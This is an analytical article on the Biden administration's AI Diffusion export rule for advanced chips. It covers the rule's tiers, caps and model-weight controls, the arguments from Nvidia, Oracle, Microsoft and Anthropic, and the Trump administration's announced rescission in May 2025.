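# Industry opposition to the Biden AI Diffusion Rule and the rule's rescission

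## What the AI Diffusion Rule would have done

The AI Diffusion Rule was a United States export regulation that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy from American firms. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, in its last full week in office, as the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". Nvidia, Oracle, Microsoft and others criticized all or part of it, while the AI developer Anthropic defended it. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. The announcement did not itself repeal the rule, and in August 2026 the government's online edition of its regulations, the eCFR, still included one of the rule's main provisions, *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*.

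### Export controls before 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls. When BIS controls an item, companies need government permission, called an export licence, to ship it to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. BIS can also create licence exceptions, which let exporters who meet set conditions ship without applying. It can announce in advance that it will approve applications unless officials find a reason to refuse (a "presumption of approval") or that it will generally refuse them (a "presumption of denial"). BIS also claims jurisdiction over chips that foreign factories make with US technology, so the controls cover Nvidia's AI processors even though they are made in Taiwan.

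In October 2022 BIS began to require licences for advanced AI chips going to China. A year later it extended the requirement to more countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they were buying. Buyers in countries without controls could still take delivery lawfully and then pass the chips on to China, which export officials call diversion. Chinese firms could also rent chips in other countries over the internet, which controls on shipments did little to prevent because no chips crossed the Chinese border. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027.

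The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the rule, gives little detail on diversion itself. It cites credible press and other open reporting that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips, but does not estimate how many.

### The drafters' case

The argument for the rule starts with the fact that training a leading AI model takes thousands of advanced chips working together for months. A government that controls where large clusters of chips are located therefore has some control over who can build such models. Earlier restrictions addressed the danger of even small numbers of chips in Chinese military hands. The new rule covered large numbers of chips almost anywhere, on the reasoning that every cluster abroad, even in an allied country, adds some risk of theft or diversion.

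BIS accepted that American developers might need large clusters overseas and that much of the benefit of AI would depend on foreign firms having access to it. It wanted the largest clusters to be in the United States and a small circle of partner countries, and everyone else to earn larger quantities of chips by meeting American security standards.

That trade had a precedent. The Carnegie Endowment's commentary *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) describes how the Emirati technology company G42 got Nvidia chips under the 2023 controls by selling its holdings in Chinese firms, removing its Huawei equipment and taking Microsoft as a partner. The administration and Microsoft both considered this a success, but the talks had taken months, and officials doubted that they could repeat them country by country. The rule was an attempt to standardize this bargain.

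### A worldwide licence and three tiers

The rule would first have required a licence to export certain chips to any destination in the world. The requirement covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, along with some weaker chips with high performance for their size. TPP, BIS's measure of computing power, is a chip's peak trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100, the industry's usual point of comparison when BIS wrote the rule, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

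Exceptions freed much of this trade from the licence requirement. One covered chips not designed or marketed for data centres, and another covered chips passing through private factories and warehouses. The most important exception depended on the country and created the three groups that commentators soon called tiers.

Tier 1 consisted of 18 partners. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Spain, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland. The others were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose places whose governments had measures against diversion and whose companies would, in its view, use advanced AI in ways that served common security interests. Buyers there were excepted from the licence requirement if they signed a one-time certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips to companies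 from outside the group. Eligibility depended on where a company had its headquarters as well as where the chips went, so the German subsidiary of a Saudi firm could not use the exception.

Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo or similar restrictions, such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule would have changed almost nothing for them because BIS already reviewed their export license applications with a presumption of denial.

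Every other country fell into Tier 2, which put India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates under the same terms. The tier also included 19 of NATO's 32 members, among them Poland and the three Baltic states. CSIS suggests that some otherwise dependable allies were left out of Tier 1 because Washington doubted they could police re-exports. The rule would have tightened controls for many Tier 2 countries, but partly eased them for some in the Middle East and Central Asia, where every purchase had required a licence and small ones no longer would.

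### How chips could reach a Tier 2 country

A Tier 2 buyer who applied for an ordinary licence could expect approval until the country as a whole reached its cap, and refusal afterwards. The cap was 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. Dividing by the H100's more exact TPP of 15,831 gives:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,831 ≈ 49,900 chips

CSIS estimated that a country's cap was worth roughly $1.25 billion of hardware at the prices of the time. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count towards it. A government that gave Washington suitable security assurances could have its country's cap doubled, to nearly 100,000 H100s. BIS required each applicant to show a real purchase order, and licences would normally lapse after a year, to stop anyone from reserving quota on speculation.

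BIS fixed the cap in units of computing power, so it would have allowed fewer chips of each new generation. By CSIS's figures, it would have allowed about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,000 of its GB300s. The total computing power allowed would have stayed the same, since 13,000 GB300s provide as much as 50,000 H100s. CSIS treats the lower chip count as a hidden tightening, but the cap would have tightened only relative to the leading clusters, which were growing several-fold.

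Three other routes lay outside the cap.

| Route into a Tier 2 country | Who could use it | Limit | In H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Any buyer without a Tier 3 parent | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | about 1,700 |
| Ordinary licence | All other buyers, sharing one national cap | 790 million TPP per country, 2025–2027 | about 49,900 |
| National validated end user | An approved data-centre company, one country at a time | 1.58 billion TPP by end of 2025, 4.27 billion by end of 2026, 5.06 billion in 2027 | about 100,000, then 270,000, then 320,000 |
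| Universal validated end user | An approved company from the United States or Tier 1 | 7 percent of the company's computing power per country | depends on the company |

Small orders needed no licence, only a certificate from the buyer and notice to BIS. The exception suited universities and ordinary businesses, and BIS counted a corporate group as a single buyer so that companies could not multiply their allowance through subsidiaries. But ten unrelated buyers using their full allowance in each of three years would have imported about 51,000 H100s, slightly more than the national cap.

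A "validated end user" is a company that BIS has vetted in advance so that it can receive chips without a licence for each shipment. BIS had opened this status to data centres in October 2024, and the rule split it in two. The national version was for companies such as G42. Its limits rose each quarter until 2027, and BIS set them about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. By 2027 a single approved company could have held more than six times the ordinary cap for its entire country, and several companies could qualify in the same country. The gap between the low national cap and the high company limits was the incentive to accept the conditions.

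Those conditions were demanding. The data centre had to meet a standard in line with FedRAMP High, the strictest of the US government's security levels for unclassified cloud services. It needed roving guards or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response, and server halls without windows. The company had to remove advanced chips and networking equipment from Tier 3 producers from its supply chain, bar former employees of Tier 3 governments and armed forces from unescorted access, and report its chip holdings to BIS twice a year. The company was also responsible for misuse, including unlawful surveillance. For a firm in a country where inexpensive Huawei equipment was widespread, compliance would have meant rebuilding part of its network.

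### The 50, 25 and 7 percent limits

Universal validated end user (UVEU) status was for companies headquartered in the United States or a Tier 1 country, in practice mainly the big American cloud providers. One approval would have let a company build data centres almost anywhere outside Tier 3, under similar security rules and with notice to BIS before each new site. Of all the AI computing power that it and its affiliates owned, the company could place no more than 25 percent outside the United States and the Tier 1 countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States.

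Take an American cloud company with computing power equal to one million H100s:

- At least 500,000 must be in the United States.
- At most 250,000 may be spread across Tier 2.
- At most 70,000 may be in any single Tier 2 country.

To use its full Tier 2 allowance, the company must spread its chips across at least four Tier 2 countries, which leaves at most 250,000 chips for Tier 1 partners abroad. Its 70,000 chips in one country would exceed the 49,900 that all ordinary licence applicants there had to share. The Carnegie Endowment explains that this was deliberate because the drafters wanted American cloud providers to act as gatekeepers for AI computing in these countries.

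The shares also tied a company's growth abroad to its growth at home. A company already at the 7 percent limit in Malaysia, for example, would have had to add about 14 chips to its worldwide total for each chip it added there (1 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 14.3).

More than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States, and more than three quarters was in the United States and Tier 1 together, according to data from the research firm SemiAnalysis reported by CSIS. The 50 and 25 percent limits therefore roughly matched where the industry as a whole already had its capacity. The 7 percent limit was more restrictive for any company that had staked its expansion on one Tier 2 country. Malaysia was the obvious example, with capacity on course to rise from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027.

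### Controls on model weights

A trained AI model consists of numbers called model weights. Anyone who has them can run the model and more easily remove its safeguards, and a thief can copy them anywhere in moments. BIS therefore added to its chip controls what National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) called the first-ever export controls on AI models.

The control on model weights applied to closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if training had taken 10²⁶ or more computational operations. According to the Carnegie Endowment, no existing model had reached that level when the rule came out. Companies headquartered in the United States or a Tier 1 country could store such weights in most of the world if the facility met the security standards. BIS would review license applications from other companies with a presumption of denial. The control also covered models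 that foreign developers trained on chips under US jurisdiction. Validated end users needed permission to train models above the threshold outside the United States and Tier 1 countries.

BIS did not control published model weights because it judged that, for the time being, their benefits outweighed their risks. A closed model no more capable than the best open one would not have needed a licence either, since there would be little reason to steal it. The threshold for control would therefore have risen as open models improved. The rule also did not restrict use of a model over the internet, so a customer in Jakarta could have kept using an American chatbot whose weights stayed in Virginia.

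The 10²⁶-operation threshold seems slightly inconsistent with the country cap, which BIS said would let Tier 2 users develop any model "short of the frontier". At 40 percent of peak speed, a realistic rate for a large training run, a country's full cap of 49,900 H100s performs about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. A single developer with all of those chips could have reached the threshold in roughly 58 days. The cap would therefore have kept a determined country below the threshold only if the chips were divided among many buyers. It would have kept the country behind the frontier only if the leading developers kept growing as fast as BIS expected.

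### Dates and leaked drafts

BIS announced the rule on 13 January 2025, and it took legal effect the same day. Because it was an interim final rule, BIS could take public comments afterwards. BIS published it in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, on 15 January. Companies had until 15 May to comply, and until 15 January 2026 for the most demanding security requirements. But exports counted against the caps from the first day, so a country could have used up part of its allowance before any exporter had to comply.

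The rule BIS announced had lighter terms for model weights than leaked versions had suggested, the Carnegie Endowment noted. Companies had 120 days from publication to comply, which gave the incoming administration nearly four months in office to decide what to do with the rule.

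## What the companies objected to, and where they disagreed

Oracle, which rents out computing power from data centres around the world, published its first critique of the rule on 19 December 2024, working from a draft before BIS had issued the rule. Nvidia criticised it on 13 January 2025, the day it was announced, and Microsoft did so on 27 February. Anthropic supported the rule on 29 April, about two weeks before companies had to comply. All four said they wanted to keep America ahead in AI, but they disagreed on whether limiting other countries' chip purchases would protect that lead or help China take it. Oracle and Microsoft both opposed the caps, but Oracle considered the security rules unworkable, while Microsoft wanted to keep them.

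### Nvidia and the gaming-PC claim

Nvidia made most of the chips that the rule would have capped. It held over 80 percent of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most advanced AI, according to *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips* (Goldman, 2025). The company was also seeking partnerships with governments, including in the Middle East.

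How much Nvidia stood to lose is less clear. In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, the SemiAnalysis researchers Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) thought that total chip shipments might hold up as construction moved to the United States and Tier 1. They still expected a large medium-term effect on Nvidia, because China would get fewer GPUs and Western demand would probably not make up the difference. By their account, part of the revenue at risk came from the trade that BIS was trying to stop.

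In Nvidia's statement, Ned Finkle, the company's vice president of government affairs, called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and said it would control technology already widely available in gaming PCs while doing nothing for American security.

The gaming claim is true only in a formal sense, and only for the most powerful cards. The control did not cover chips that had a TPP below 4,800 and were neither designed nor marketed for data centres. A few gaming cards, including Nvidia's RTX 4090, exceed that threshold, so the worldwide licence requirement formally applied to them. But the exception for chips not meant for data centres let such cards go to any country outside Tier 3, provided the buyer had no Tier 3 parent. Patel and colleagues note that exporters using it did not have to notify BIS. A shop in Warsaw or Jakarta could have kept selling the RTX 4090. The 2023 controls had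 already effectively banned the card in China.

Finkle's claim that the rule would do nothing for security is also too strong. According to Patel and colleagues, traders were re-exporting restricted Nvidia chips to China from countries without controls, and a meaningful number of H100s were available from Chinese clouds and marketplaces. A worldwide licence requirement would have made this harder for large shipments but done less about small orders, which needed no licence. Patel and colleagues called this a loophole and expected smugglers who worked in small lots to continue, though with more of a paper trail. They pointed to Huawei's use of shell companies to get other restricted goods. Finkle could have argued that the rule heavily burdened lawful buyers while leaving smugglers an obvious way around it, but he did not.

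### Oracle's case against the process and the security standard

By SemiAnalysis's count, Oracle was far over the geographic limits for universal validated end users, and Patel and colleagues thought it stood to lose more than any other American cloud company. Ken Glueck, the executive vice president who wrote Oracle's three posts on the rule, did not mention this.

Glueck complained repeatedly that nobody had consulted the industry. *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (Glueck, 2024) called for active engagement with companies, and he later asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to withdraw the rule and start again with a published proposal. He was largely right on the facts. BIS described a year of work with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, the intelligence agencies and unnamed technical experts, but mentioned no consultation with companies. The law did not require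 any, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS issue such rules without prior notice and comment. BIS did arrange a public online briefing for 15 January, two days after the rule took effect (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

Companies did, however, know some of the draft's contents before the rule was published. Glueck's December post listed all 20 countries in the draft's top tier. His post of 5 January reported that the draft gave companies 60 days to prepare, and the published rule gave them 120. In Breaking Defense's *White House tries to tighten AI export controls amidst industry outrage*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official under Biden, says his understanding is that the government lengthened the comment period because of industry concerns. In the same weeks BIS dropped Poland and Switzerland from the top tier, the opposite of what Oracle wanted. The early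 pressure seems to have won companies more time but not a longer list of trusted countries.

In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Glueck (2025) objected to the rule's security standard, FedRAMP High, on grounds of cost. He wrote that the standard exists to protect the US government's own data and that thousands of commercial data centres had never had a reason to meet it. A month later, in *America Last?*, Glueck (2025) said that no foreign site could meet it, because one of its controls requires data centres to be in places under US jurisdiction.

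The second version rests on too literal a reading of the rule. BIS required compliance with the government catalogue of security controls underlying FedRAMP, in a form certified as appropriate for the programme and "consistent with the security requirements associated with FedRAMP High", but not a FedRAMP authorization itself. The programme existed to approve data centres abroad, so requiring them to be in the United States would have defeated its purpose. Still, BIS never expressly waived the location control, and a cautious company would have wanted a written waiver. The cost objection is stronger. An independent assessor would have had to certify each company's compliance every year, and Glueck's point that this would change the economics of building abroad is hard to dispute.

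### "Three and a half" countries

Glueck's best-known piece of arithmetic was also in the February post. Glueck divided the 25 percent limit for Tier 2 as a whole by the 7 percent limit for any one country there:

25 ÷ 7 ≈ 3.57

He concluded that the rule reduced 143 countries to "three and a half" and that most of the world would get no chips from American companies operating under this status.

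The division is correct, but the conclusion does not follow, because no company had to reach the 7 percent ceiling in any country. The result is the minimum number of countries in which a company could use up its allowance, not the maximum. A company with computing power equal to one million H100s could have put the equivalent of 10,000 in each of 25 Tier 2 countries, or about 1,750 in each of Glueck's 143. Each competitor would have had its own allowance, and local buyers had the other routes.

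Part of the complaint still holds, because companies build large data centres where power and land are cheap rather than spreading them evenly across countries. A company that used its full 7 percent in each of three countries would have had 4 percent left for all the others.

Glueck made a stronger but less famous argument in the same post. Because the limits were shares of a company's total, Oracle could have sent more GPUs to Malaysia by installing more in Texas to run payroll software. Glueck argued that the danger of having a given number of chips in a given country doesn't depend on what the company does at home. That objection is sound if the limits were purely a security measure, but they also served to keep most computing power in the United States, and a share is the natural unit for that purpose. Glueck called this "market allocation", which fairly describes that part of the rule.

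### Would buyers have turned to Huawei?

The arguments in all of Oracle's posts, and in Microsoft's, depend on the prediction that countries short of American chips would buy Chinese ones. The precedent is telecommunications, where Huawei won much of the world market with cheap, subsidized equipment. Glueck also argued that buyers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, because GPUs work in parallel. He called this "Mario's Law", after the video game.

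Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists Nvidia's GB200 at 2,500 trillion operations a second and 1,200 watts, and Huawei's Ascend 910C at 780 trillion and 750 watts. Matching one GB200 therefore takes about 3.2 Huawei chips and 2,400 watts. By this rough check, Mario's Law holds, but the Huawei chips use twice the electricity, and the comparison doesn't count the added difficulty of connecting more chips or using Huawei's less mature software.

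The harder problem for China was making enough chips. Anthropic cited an estimate that only 20 percent of Huawei's earlier Ascend 910B chips came out free of defects. Chinese developers were themselves short of computing power, so each chip sold to Brazil would have left one fewer for them. Patel and colleagues called it incorrect to argue that China could use the rule to gain influence abroad. But Glueck's claim was partly about what would happen later. He argued that unmet demand would bring Chinese manufacturers customers and capital, so Beijing would no longer need to subsidize them. Production figures from early 2025 cannot disprove that. The dispute depends on how quickly Chinese output would grow, and BIS had set its allocations only to the end of 2027.

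Glueck wrote that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American companies by 80 percent and hand it to the Chinese. He gave no calculation, and the figure is too high. More than three quarters of the world's AI data-centre capacity was in the United States and Tier 1, so losing every sale elsewhere would have shrunk the market by closer to a quarter. Tier 2 might have had a larger share of future sales, but Patel and colleagues expected most new capacity to go to Tier 1 as well, mainly to the United States.

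In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled leading American ones, and both sides used it as evidence. Glueck cited early reports that DeepSeek had trained it on weaker chips. He wrote that countries that could not get American technology would build on DeepSeek's models and Chinese clouds instead. In the same post he called DeepSeek "far more evolutionary than revolutionary" and said that America still led. Anthropic drew the opposite lesson, pointing out that DeepSeek had bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before controls applied to them. It also quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who named the chip embargo as the company's main constraint. Liang estimated that Chinese laboratories might need up to four times the computing power to get equivalent results.

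R1 shows that a company with limited hardware can build a model close to the frontier. But it is little evidence of which chips a data centre in Riyadh would buy, since a freely available model can run on American chips as well as Chinese ones.

### Microsoft and the charge of regulatory capture

Microsoft wanted to amend the rule. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, the company's president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to remove the numerical caps and to stop placing friendly countries in Tier 2, naming Switzerland, Poland, Greece, Singapore, India, Indonesia, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. He wanted it to keep the requirement for certified, secure data centres and the restrictions on use, and to give the Commerce Department enough resources to enforce them.

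Smith was open about Microsoft's stake. The company planned to spend $80 billion that year on AI infrastructure, more than half of it in the United States, and had just announced a $700 million expansion in Poland. His main argument was that customers in Tier 2 countries would hesitate to rely on a supplier that might not be able to sell them more computing power later.

The Polish project was in little danger. At Anthropic's valuation of about $40 million for 1,700 H100s, $700 million would buy fewer than 30,000, even if all of it went on chips. That is well within a single country's ordinary cap, and Microsoft, as a universal validated end user, would not have had to draw on the cap at all. The concern was about later growth, and it was reasonable. Patel and colleagues calculated that Microsoft's planned investments in Malaysia would bring it right up against the 7 percent limit.

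They nevertheless described the rule as "effectively regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google", meaning that the companies had shaped the regulation to their own advantage. These three could expect approval as universal validated end users and were already well within the 50 and 25 percent limits. Smaller cloud companies based in Tier 2 would have faced national caps or a demanding application, and Oracle would have had to change its plans. The largest companies would have gained customers whom others could no longer serve.

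This is good evidence about who would have gained from the rule, but not about who shaped it. BIS had its own reason to favour large American cloud providers, since it wanted them to act as gatekeepers. Smith's post also complicates the charge, because he wanted to abolish the country caps that held back Microsoft's foreign competitors. Still, his proposal suited Microsoft, because without the caps it could have expanded without limit in Malaysia, while strict security standards would have remained a heavier burden for small competitors than for Microsoft.

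### Anthropic's support

Anthropic's business was selling access to AI models, for which it needed chips. In its comment to BIS, it said that a chip shortage was limiting American AI laboratories and that there would not be enough chips and electrical equipment in the near term to build both at home and abroad. A rule that held back foreign buyers would have left more for companies like Anthropic and hindered DeepSeek, a competitor. Anthropic's stated reasons, however, were that it expected extremely powerful AI as early as late 2026 or 2027 and thought the first country to have it would gain a decisive advantage.

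If chips were that scarce, the caps would have cost Nvidia little, because American buyers would have bought the chips that Malaysian buyers could not. But Patel and colleagues reported in January that H100 prices were falling steeply, which suggests that at least older chips were no longer in short supply.

Anthropic asked BIS to keep the rule in force during any revision and to tighten parts of it:

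- reduce the 1,700-chip allowance for orders without a licence, which it considered a smuggling risk;
- require countries at high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with Washington before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips;
- give BIS more money and staff for enforcement.

It also proposed one relaxation, which would let Tier 2 countries with strong security and export controls move up and obtain more chips.

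Its evidence on smuggling is uneven. In one example, a woman hid processors in a false pregnancy bump, but they were ordinary Intel computer processors. In another, a South Korean operation sent 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million to China. At about $226 each, roughly a hundredth of the price of an H100, these were not leading AI processors either. A Singapore case is much more relevant. By Anthropic's account, prosecutors alleged a $390 million scheme to move servers containing Nvidia chips to DeepSeek.

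Anthropic also warned that Chinese companies were stockpiling before the 15 May compliance date, so any delay would help them. The figures it cited were for other goods, such as the $16 billion of orders placed for the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, before Washington restricted it. They show that Chinese buyers rush to buy ahead of controls, but not how many chips were reaching China through third countries in the spring of 2025.

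Anthropic and Oracle reached different conclusions about the rule, but both said it would steer data-centre construction towards the United States. Anthropic considered this a benefit and compared AI infrastructure to the solar panel and battery industries, which began in America and moved to China. Oracle considered it government interference in the market.

### How the companies pressed their case

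Breaking Defense reported that the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's main trade body, said it was "deeply disappointed" when the rule came out, and that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, expressed "serious concerns". Officials answered that the rule would speed up much of the trade, and one told reporters that it removed long licensing delays even for small quantities of chips. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said she hoped the next administration would make full use of the 120-day comment period.

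The companies wrote with the second Trump administration in mind. Nvidia's Ned Finkle credited the first Trump administration with laying the foundation for America's strength in AI and looked forward to a return to its policies. Microsoft's Brad Smith quoted Vice President Vance with approval and presented chip exports as a way to reduce the trade deficit. Anthropic argued that the Biden rule built on Trump's export controls and praised his administration's recent restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip.

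Such directness was new for Nvidia. Goldman observed that the company had usually left policy disputes to trade associations and had spent little on lobbying in Washington ($90,000 in 2022 and $500,000 in 2023, according to OpenSecrets). Nvidia was becoming more active in politics, but both sums predate the rule, so they don't show a campaign against it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a January 2025 interview that he would be delighted to be invited to Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida residence, but his remark is not evidence of a meeting about the rule.

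The formal channel for comments on the rule was the public docket, BIS-2025-0001, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) had recorded 67 comments by mid-May. Anyone could file one, and the total does not distinguish supporters from opponents. Anthropic's comment asked BIS to keep the rule.

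## How the Trump administration came to drop the rule in May 2025

When Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule was already in legal effect, and exporters had 115 days left before they had to comply. His officials soon signalled that they disliked the rule, but they did not confirm until 7 May that they would drop it, and they had still not agreed on a replacement.

### A review without a verdict

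In his first week in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which was separate from the chip rule. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that he had also signalled a review of all Biden-era guidance on AI. In a trade memorandum of 20 January, he ordered the Commerce Department to assess export controls and report back.

Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, referred to that memorandum when senators asked about the rule. He wrote that he was "not in a position to predict the outcome", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025). At his hearing on 29 January, he seemed more inclined to tighten controls. He told senators that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had bought "tons" of Nvidia chips by getting around the restrictions, and that this had to end, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek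 Isn't 'Above Board'* (2025).

Jeffrey Kessler, nominated to run BIS, went further a month later. In *Prepared Statement of Jeffrey I. Kessler* (2025), he promised strong enforcement but warned against burdening American companies with "overly complex rules". In his written answers to the Senate Banking Committee, he wrote "I have concerns about the AI Diffusion Rule" and said he would look for more effective and less burdensome ways to address the problem. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked him to keep the requirement that American companies hold half their computing power in the United States. He favoured incentives to build there but did not commit to that share. The Senate confirmed him on 13 March.

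### April: officials consider bargaining country by country

In mid-April seven Republican senators asked Lutnick to withdraw the rule and propose an alternative before 15 May. On 30 April a group of House members called for withdrawal or "fundamental changes" to the rule's structure in a letter (Office of Representative McCormick, 2025).

By then, officials were discussing what might replace the rule. Freifeld, in *Trump officials eye changes to Biden era AI chip export rules*, reported from three unnamed sources that the administration might abolish the tiers and require licences worldwide, with access depending on agreements between governments. Wilbur Ross, commerce secretary in Trump's first term, told her that some people were pushing to eliminate the tiers but it was "still a work in progress". Lutnick had said in March that he wanted to include export controls in trade talks, and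 separate agreements would make chips easier to use as leverage.

One source told Freifeld that officials were also considering lowering the maximum order exempt from licensing from about 1,700 H100s to 500. Anthropic wanted this kind of change. For months officials had said they wanted a rule that was "stronger but simpler", and in late April the limits could still have ended up tighter in some respects.

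### The announcements of 7 to 13 May

Bloomberg reported on 7 May that the administration would not enforce the rule, and Commerce confirmed the same day that it planned to rescind and replace it. A spokeswoman called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". She said officials "didn't like the tiered system" and considered the rule "unenforceable" (Freifeld and Bajwa, 2025, *Trump administration to rescind and replace Biden-era global AI chip export curbs*). She had no timetable for a replacement and said officials were still debating the best course.

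At a Senate hearing the next day, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, said Trump had confirmed the plan. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "the Biden AI diffusion rule must go" if America was to win the AI race. CNAS's *How the United States Can Win the Global Tech Race* (2025) dates the post to 8 May, and Bloomberg reported it on the morning of 9 May.

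Sacks gave a fuller explanation in Riyadh on 13 May, at an investment forum that opened Trump's tour of the Gulf. According to Maccioni, Saba and colleagues, he said that Washington wanted to keep advanced chips from hostile countries and had never meant the policy to apply to friends and allies. He saw no risk with "a friend like Saudi Arabia" and thought people had greatly misunderstood the problem of diversion.

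BIS announced the rescission the same day, and Kessler instructed enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS promised to publish a regulation formalizing the rescission and, at an unspecified time, a replacement, but it did not remove the rule from the regulations. The older controls stayed in force, including those on China and the licence requirements that already applied to more than 40 countries.

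The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first said in its press release that the Commerce Department had "initiated a rescission". BIS changed this to "announced a rescission" in the updated version, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). A summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), noted the update on 16 May. The later wording is more careful, since "initiated" could suggest that a legal process was under way. Several news outlets nevertheless reported that the rule was already gone.

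BIS also softened a sentence about Huawei. It first announced guidance that using the company's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world violated American export controls. It then updated the release to describe the guidance as a warning about the "risks" of using advanced Chinese chips, including certain Ascend models.

American regulations forbid anyone to buy, sell or use a controlled item knowing that someone has broken export law in making or shipping it. In its guidance, BIS said it would presume that this prohibition applied to Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips, because Huawei had probably designed them with American software, or had them made on equipment derived from American technology, without permission. A company in Brazil could therefore face penalties for using the chips even if no American took part. BIS made an exception for companies that obtained a chip only to test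 it or take it apart.

A second document covered training AI models for companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Supplying chips or technical help could require a licence if the supplier knew the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The third listed eleven warning signs of diversion and the checks exporters should make on new customers, especially data-centre operators outside a group of close partners. The law firm Steptoe concluded that the administration had changed its strategy without retreating broadly from AI export controls.

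### Company pressure

AP's *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* described Commerce as "responding to complaints from the tech industry and other countries". The news analysis *For Trump, It's a New Era of Deal-Making With Tech's Most-Coveted Commodity* said more cautiously that officials "seemed to agree" with Nvidia and Oracle that the rule would backfire. In statements that month, Kessler and Sacks gave policy reasons and did not credit any company.

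Nvidia had access to Trump. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met him in Washington early in the year and discussed semiconductor policy, though Combs (2025) reported in *AI chip export rules* that the details were unknown. Fortune (2025) published a photograph of the two men speaking at the White House on 30 April, a week before the Commerce statement. Huang was also in Saudi Arabia with Trump when BIS made its announcement, and one news story inferred from the timing that Nvidia's flattery had "seemingly paid off". Huang may well have raised the rule with Trump, but these meetings don't prove that he did or that it made a difference.

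The wording of the official statements is not much better evidence of industry influence. Nvidia had complained in January of a "200-plus-page regulatory morass", and Commerce called the rule overly complex and bureaucratic in May. Microsoft had objected to placing friendly countries in Tier 2, and BIS said the rule would have downgraded dozens of them to "second-tier status". But companies also echoed the administration. Microsoft had quoted Vance, and Nvidia cited high-paying jobs and the trade deficit when it welcomed the decision. Officials could also have concluded that the rule was complicated by reading it themselves.

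Microsoft had asked the administration to drop the caps and keep the security requirements, while Nvidia had pushed for complete repeal. The administration's decision not to enforce any of the rule was closer to Nvidia's position. It also helped Oracle, which was planning a large expansion in Malaysia. But Bloomberg Law's *Trump to Rescind Global Chip Curbs, Prep New AI Restrictions* (2025) reported that officials intended to impose new curbs on Malaysia and Thailand because chips had reached China through them. Curbs on Malaysia could have hurt Oracle again.

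### The H20 chip as a test

A few weeks before it dropped the rule, the administration had overruled Nvidia on chip sales to China, where the company's loss was much easier to measure. The H20 was the most advanced AI chip Nvidia could still legally sell there. In early April Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago. Afterwards the White House put planned restrictions on the chip on hold, according to two unnamed sources in WBHM's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*. Within days the government required a licence for H20 sales to China anyway, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge.

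Nvidia lost the dispute over the H20 requirement even though it had a large market at stake. Huang expected China to become a $50 billion market for AI chips within a couple of years, whereas the company's losses from the Diffusion Rule were uncertain. But China was a rival, and the rule's caps restricted sales to countries that the administration wanted to do business with. Nvidia may therefore have persuaded officials to drop the caps, which they already partly wanted to do, even though it could not change their position on China.

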